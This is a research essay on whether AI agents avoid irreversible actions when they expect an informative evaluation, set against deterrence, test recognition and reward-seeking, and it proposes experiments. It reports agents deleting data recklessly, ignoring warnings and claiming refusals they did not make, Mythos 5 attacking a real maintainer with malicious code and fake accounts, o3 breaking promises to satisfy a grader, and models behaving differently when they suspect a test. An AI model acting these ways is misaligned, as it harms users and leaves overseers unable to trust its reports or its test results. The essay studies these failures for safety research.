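Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that a company will keep its archive. If it does, a slow format yields 3 for certain, while a fast format yields 4 with 80 percent probability and otherwise nothing. If the company abandons the archive, both formats yield 0. An agent that doesn't know the company's decision is choosing between a 25 percent chance of 3 and a 20 percent chance of 4. If it knows the company will keep the archive, it is choosing between a certain 3 and an 80 percent chance of 4. An expected-utility maximizer whose utility equals the payoff picks the fast format in both cases.

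Many people switch to the certain payoff in the second case. We can model this with an agent that values a chance p of winning x at x × p/(2 − p), which gives extra weight to certainty.

| Situation | Slow format | Fast format | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's decision unknown | 0.429 | 0.444 | Fast |
| Company will keep the archive | 3 | 2.667 | Slow |

Suppose the company will announce its decision before the agent chooses. If the company keeps the archive, the agent will choose the slow format. Today, the agent values this prospect, a 25 percent chance of a payoff of 3, at 0.429. Without the announcement, it would choose the fast format, which it values at 0.444. It would therefore give up a little payoff to avoid hearing the decision before it chooses.

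The decision theorist Peter Wakker drew attention to this problem in 1988. Expected utility rests on an independence condition, under which adding the same chance of the same outcome to two gambles never changes which one the agent prefers. An agent that violates this condition can be worse off with a signal that is more informative in Blackwell's sense, as in the case above.

The example also reverses Epstein's all-or-nothing result. Suppose the agent can commit irrevocably to the fast format today for 98 percent of the payoff, an option it values at 0.436. If no announcement is coming, it waits, because waiting is worth 0.444. An expected announcement lowers the value of waiting to 0.429, so the agent commits, even though the announcement is accurate, free and relevant.

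The reversal occurs only if the agent foresees that it will switch to the slow format and cannot stop itself. If it can stick to today's plan, or wrongly believes it can, the announcement gives it more plans to choose from and removes none, so waiting still looks at least as good as before.

A test of transitivity would not detect this agent, because the agent assigns a single number to every gamble and so ranks gambles consistently. The relevant test is whether a model values a gamble at the average of its outcomes' values. *Utility Engineering* analyzes this property, but a model could satisfy it when answering a questionnaire and still violate it while carrying out a task.

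### Recognizing an action that cannot be undone

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which later options its present action removes. Suppose the agent that can convert any share of the archive wrongly believes it can restore the originals later without losing anything. It will convert everything today for the storage benefit, whatever evaluation is coming, so the precautionary effect disappears.

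In the all-or-nothing example, the same mistake can reverse the effect. Suppose the format is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, so that converting the archive permanently is worth −5 on average. With no evaluation coming, the agent has no reason to convert. With the 80 percent evaluation coming, it expects a payoff of 2 from converting today and restoring the originals after a bad result. It expects only 1.8 from waiting for the result before converting, because delay reduces the payoff. Expecting the evaluation therefore leads the agent to convert today, but it cannot restore the originals, so its average payoff is −5.

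The evidence that models respond to irreversibility comes mainly from tests that ask them to judge an action. Most of Pochampally's scenarios come in pairs that are meant to differ in one feature. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the agent proposes either to move an image to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, or to delete it permanently. Models chose to act less often when the action was irreversible, by 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points depending on the model. This range is uncertain because only 12 pairs varied reversibility, and they were built from three kinds of situation. Of the 24 pairs that varied either reversibility or stakes, 13 also changed something else.

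Models were less careful when they carried out tasks themselves. Pochampally turned 48 scenarios into tasks with simulated tools, and every model asked the user less often than when it judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5 percent of its judgments but ended only 4.2 percent of its tasks with a question. The cause is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways, including whether the model saw a proposed action and whether the prompt mentioned permission. A general inability to follow rules is probably not the cause, since three of the models applied explicit written policies with at least 97.3 percent accuracy.

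*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in working software environments. In one version of each task the agent should act, and in the other a single change, such as a contradictory instruction, means it should stop or ask. The best model handled both versions correctly in 59.5 percent of pairs. Agents refused about as often when a task involved changing data or sending something (63 percent) as when it only required a report (62 percent).

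The two studies made different comparisons, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with Pochampally's. Pochampally changed whether one action within a scenario was reversible, while Liu and colleagues compared different tasks, and some changes to data are reversible. Liu and colleagues' agents were also using tools, the setting in which Pochampally's models asked least.

Some of the failures closely resemble the archive problem. Liu and colleagues asked agents to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory conditions. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, although they could have checked first without losing anything. In other tasks, a warning appeared only while the agent was working. In 74 percent of the failures on these tasks, the agent had received the warning from a tool and went ahead anyway. A better evaluation has little value to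 an agent that ignores results like this.

An agent may also recognize an action as harmful and still take it. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that analysis of the model's internal activity indicates it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. Pochampally cites other researchers' finding that agents identified a command as dangerous when asked directly but still took risky actions during tasks.

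### Caution that developers train or add

Developers now train models specifically to avoid destroying data. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered a user's edits. In training, OpenAI had a simulated user make conflicting edits while the model worked, and rewarded the model if it did not revert them. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 for avoiding destructive actions, up from 0.76 for its predecessor, according to OwnYourAI, a website that reproduces the results.

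Later models did not improve steadily. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), an article on file deletions by GPT-5.6 Sol, reports that the rate of destructive behavior in OpenAI's internal simulations rose from 0.003 percent for GPT-5.5 to 0.019 percent for Sol. OpenAI attributed Sol's conduct partly to an assumption that anything users had not clearly prohibited was allowed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions in browsing and workplace tests.

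Rewarding a model for leaving edits alone makes it safer but does not teach it to respond to the prospect of learning more, because the reward is the same whether or not somebody will soon explain what the edits were for. The model may therefore learn a fixed habit of restraint, as with the bonus for keeping future tasks possible. If such a model converts few records before an evaluation, it might have converted just as few if no evaluation were planned.

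In some systems, the caution comes from outside the model. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent system in which developers label each type of action as "always", "maybe" or "never" irreversible. The system asks the user to approve every "always" action, such as uploading a file, and carries out "never" actions, such as scrolling, without asking. For "maybe" actions, a separate language model decides whether the user must approve. These rules do not depend on whether better information is coming. Counting only completed actions would measure the combined caution of the agent, the approval system and the user. To find out whether the agent itself responds to a coming evaluation, an experimenter would have to record the actions it proposes before the approval system checks them.

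## What AI agents do when they expect to be evaluated

If a model takes fewer irreversible actions after reading that a safety evaluation is coming, the three possible explanations are the precautionary effect, deterrence and test recognition.

If the precautionary effect causes the restraint and the theorem's conditions hold, restraint should increase with the accuracy of the evaluation, or at least not decrease, even if nobody will penalize the model. If deterrence is the cause, restraint should increase with the size of the penalty and the chance of detection, whether or not the model learns anything. In test recognition, the model believes it is being tested now and behaves accordingly, so an evaluation next week matters only if mentioning it makes the model suspect a test today.

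| Change in the situation | Precautionary effect | Deterrence | Test recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A more accurate result that the model can use, no penalty | More restraint | No change | No change |
| The result arrives after the model's last choice | Restraint disappears | No change | No change |
| A larger or more likely penalty | No change | More restraint | No change |
| Stronger signs that this is a test | No change | No change | Usually more restraint |

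A more accurate evaluation can also increase deterrence if violations are penalized, because it is more likely to catch them. An experiment on the precautionary effect therefore has to remove the penalty.

### Recognizing a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or internal, that it is being tested. Anthropic measures it by examining the model's internal activity during automated audits and scoring each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the awareness influenced a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how awareness changes the model's behavior. A model could get the same score whether it became more or less careful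 when it noticed a test.

An incident in July 2026 shows why it matters whether expecting an evaluation makes an agent more or less cautious. During a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas" in the exercise. According to AISI (2026), the attack caused no real-world harm.

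In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation to test whether this belief explained the attack. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, inserting up to 16 statements suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run. When the summary also included an instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

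The model's stated belief about its target therefore predicted its actions poorly. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, because all the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and that conclusion allowed the model to continue. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but a human who uses such assistants would have the same file.

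A larger test used 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to measure how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Opus 4.8 in 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. Three newer Anthropic models, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in at most 1 percent.

The newer models also suspected far more often that somebody was testing their alignment (whether they act as intended). Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether the newer models are better aligned or just better at recognizing alignment tests.

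Suspecting an alignment test generally led models not to attack, whereas believing the targets were simulated gave them a justification for attacking. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its attack rate may not show what it would do on the real internet. The study did not vary what the models expected to learn later, so it is evidence about test recognition but not about the precautionary effect.

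### Fines and audits

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested deterrence in twelve models acting as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental regulation required certified vendors for large purchases. The cheapest certified vendor charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so compliance cost an extra $2,400. The prompt either mentioned no fine or gave one of three combinations: a $2,400 fine with an unlikely audit, a $4,800 fine with a possible audit, or a $7,200 fine with a likely audit.

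When the prompt stated the regulation as a command, adding the smallest fine lowered compliance in seven of the twelve models, an effect that deterrence alone could not produce. Compliance fell from 100 to 34 percent in Gemini 3 Flash and from 100 to 48 percent in Gemma 4 31B. The smaller declines may be due to chance, since each figure comes from at most 25 runs. With the largest fine and a likely audit, Gemini 3 Flash returned to 100 percent compliance.

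Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centers, in which parents picked up their children late more often after the centers introduced a fine. The parents seem to have treated the fine as a price. Similarly, some models seem to have treated the regulation as binding until the prompt included the penalty for breaking it.

Because the audit would take place after the purchase, the model could not use its result, so the precautionary effect could not influence the choice. Mentioning a weak audit still made one model less cautious, lowering its compliance by 66 percentage points. A model that becomes bolder when told of a future evaluation may be responding to signs that enforcement is weak.

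The main experiment raised the fine and the likelihood of an audit together, so it cannot separate their effects. In another condition, the prompt added that a similar company had been fined. When the fine was smallest and the prompt stated the regulation as a fact instead of a command, this addition raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8 to 92 percent. It may have made detection seem more likely, but it may also have made the rule seem more legitimate.

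*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared language models with people in a game where players contribute tokens and can punish one another. When punishment was available, people contributed about twelve more tokens in the final round, while the models contributed between 0.25 and 2.32 fewer, depending on their size. The threat of punishment can make models more cautious, less cautious or neither, so an experimenter cannot assume that deterrence explains a model's restraint.

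### Agents that seek approval

A model may also pursue a good evaluation result for its own sake. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be the process that scores the model during training, a test's scoring system, or a monitor in deployment.

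An honest model and a reward-seeking one behave alike as long as the grader rewards honesty. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, these preferences are swapped. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. The researchers repeated this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training.

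| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards task completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 percent | 24 percent |
| Late | 87 percent | 9 percent |

In the late version, keeping the promise depended largely on believing that the grader would reward it. Reinforcement learning seems to have strengthened this tendency, since the difference this belief made grew from 16 percentage points in the early version to 78 in the late one. These versions are not the o3 that OpenAI released, so the figures do not measure how common reward-seeking is in models people use. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests had a similar effect, raising its average shift toward the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

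An agent that seeks approval wants a good grade for its own sake, not for any information the evaluation provides. The signal in Epstein's model arrives before a later decision, but a grade usually arrives when the agent has nothing left to decide, so keeping its options open would gain it nothing.

Such an agent may still respond to how accurate an evaluation is. Suppose its payoff is 1 if the grader approves and 0 otherwise. If it converts the customer archive, the grader approves when the new format passes the engineers' evaluation. If it leaves the archive alone, the grader approves with a fixed probability.

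| Probability that the format is unsafe | Approval for leaving the archive alone | Approval for converting, 50 percent accuracy | Approval for converting, 100 percent accuracy | Effect of better accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | Agent switches to converting |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Agent switches to leaving it alone |

In the second row, the agent becomes more cautious as the evaluation becomes more accurate, as an agent showing the precautionary effect would. But this agent will learn nothing it can use, and it holds back because a perfect evaluation is more likely to fail the format. The agent would then lose the grader's approval.

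The timing of the evaluation result can distinguish the two kinds of agent. If the result will arrive after the last chance to convert, an agent that wants to avoid corrupting data has no reason to wait. The approval-seeking agent will behave as before, as long as the grade still depends on the result.

A reward-seeking agent can show a genuine precautionary effect if it expects to learn what the grader rewards. For example, an agent that will see the grading criteria before its last choice has a reason to avoid irreversible actions until it sees them. Here the criteria are the signal and the grade is the payoff.

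### The closest existing experiment

A brief search found no experiment that gives an AI agent an irreversible action and varies only how informative a future evaluation will be. The closest is *FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026), which simulates online orders. The model receives an order whose payment is still pending. It can ship the goods immediately, which it cannot undo, or wait and check a reliable source that returns "unknown" until the payment has succeeded or failed. Waiting uses up some of the eight minutes before the delivery deadline.

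Three Gemini models made this check in 99.6 percent of runs and took an irreversible action too early in 0.4 percent. Their prompt included an explanation that a pending payment has no outcome yet, but no instruction to wait or to use a particular tool. A simple program that shipped at the first sign of payment acted too early in 66 percent of tasks.

These results show that models can hold back when decisive information will arrive soon. However, the check was always accurate, so a model with a fixed habit of not shipping unpaid goods would have behaved the same way. The models' errors are consistent with such a habit. Sharma included pairs of orders that looked identical at first, but one payment would succeed and the other would fail. The models tended to err by losing profit on the orders whose payments succeeded, rather than by shipping goods that nobody had paid for.

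In some tasks, the outcome came after the delivery deadline, too late to be useful. Gemini 3.6 Flash lost money on these tasks, as did a program that always waited for confirmation. Neither could know in advance that the outcome would be late. A simulation that announced the delay would test whether models wait for information because they can use it.

### Varying only the accuracy of the evaluation

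A direct test of the precautionary effect would hold the payoffs and prior probabilities fixed, include no penalty, and vary only the stated accuracy of the evaluation. The experimenter would record how often the model takes the irreversible action at each level of accuracy.

For example, suppose converting the archive is worth 10 if the format is safe and −10 if it is unsafe, and the probability that it is unsafe is 0.3. Waiting a week reduces both the gain and the loss by a fifth. Converting today then has an expected value of 4, and waiting is better only if the evaluation is more than 80 percent accurate.

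A second task should reverse the prediction. The earlier storage license example does this because a good evaluation makes the old system less useful as a fallback. The table gives the expected values for both tasks, with the payoffs in the license example multiplied by ten.

| Accuracy | Convert today | Wait | Better choice | Cancel the license | Renew it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
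| 50 percent | 4 | 3.2 | Convert | 7 | 8 | Renew |
| 70 percent | 4 | 3.2 | Convert | 9 | 8 | Cancel |
| 90 percent | 4 | 4.8 | Wait | 11 | 9 | Cancel |
| 100 percent | 4 | 5.6 | Wait | 12 | 10 | Cancel |

As the evaluation's accuracy rises, an expected-utility maximizer switches from the irreversible action to the cautious one in the archive task, and does the opposite in the license task. A model that has simply learned to be careful before accurate evaluations would become more careful in both. An evaluation with 50 percent accuracy is a better baseline than no evaluation because it provides no information but barely changes the prompt's wording.

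Another version of the archive task would deliver the result after the last chance to convert. Waiting would then be worth 3.2 regardless of accuracy, so the model should always convert today. If it still held back more as accuracy increased, the cause would have to be something other than the value of the information, such as approval-seeking or an expected penalty.

The prompt should make clear that the engineers are evaluating the format and not the model, to avoid suggesting a penalty. It should not add that an audit of the model is unlikely, since similar wording made some models less compliant in the purchasing experiment.

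It is harder to keep a model from recognizing a test, but this recognition can explain a difference between accuracy levels only if it is more common at some levels than at others. The experimenter should therefore measure how often the model suspects a test at each level. If a model suspects a test and never converts, the experiment could not detect any added restraint, because the model would already be as restrained as possible.

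Højmark and colleagues' method of training models on invented documents might reduce this problem. They did not state the grader's preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognize the statement as a test, and they suggest using invented documents to study other behavior that evaluation awareness would distort. An experimenter could train one copy of a model on documents that say the engineers' evaluation is 60 percent accurate and another on documents that say it is 90 percent accurate. However, in some settings their models often failed to recall the new beliefs.

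If the prompt lists every payoff and probability, the model may treat the task as an arithmetic exercise. A more realistic prompt could instead describe the evaluation's record, such as being right about nine of the last ten formats. Comparing the two versions would show whether a model that can calculate the value of waiting also considers it in ordinary work.

The experimenter should also check whether the model is willing to wait at all. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a suitable task, in which an agent can take a reward of 1 at any step or receive 2 if it waits 20 steps. Waiting brings a larger reward but no information about which choice is better. A model that will not wait in this task may also fail to wait for an evaluation, even if it understands the value of the result.

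Experimenters should measure caution by counting the agent's actions in the record of tool calls rather than relying on its own reports. Liu and colleagues found that some agents took irreversible actions and then claimed to have refused.

Small samples would reveal only large effects. An experimenter would need nearly 400 runs at each of two accuracy levels to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in conversions from 60 to 50 percent between them. The runs should use several equivalent wordings of the question, since a model's choices can change with its format.
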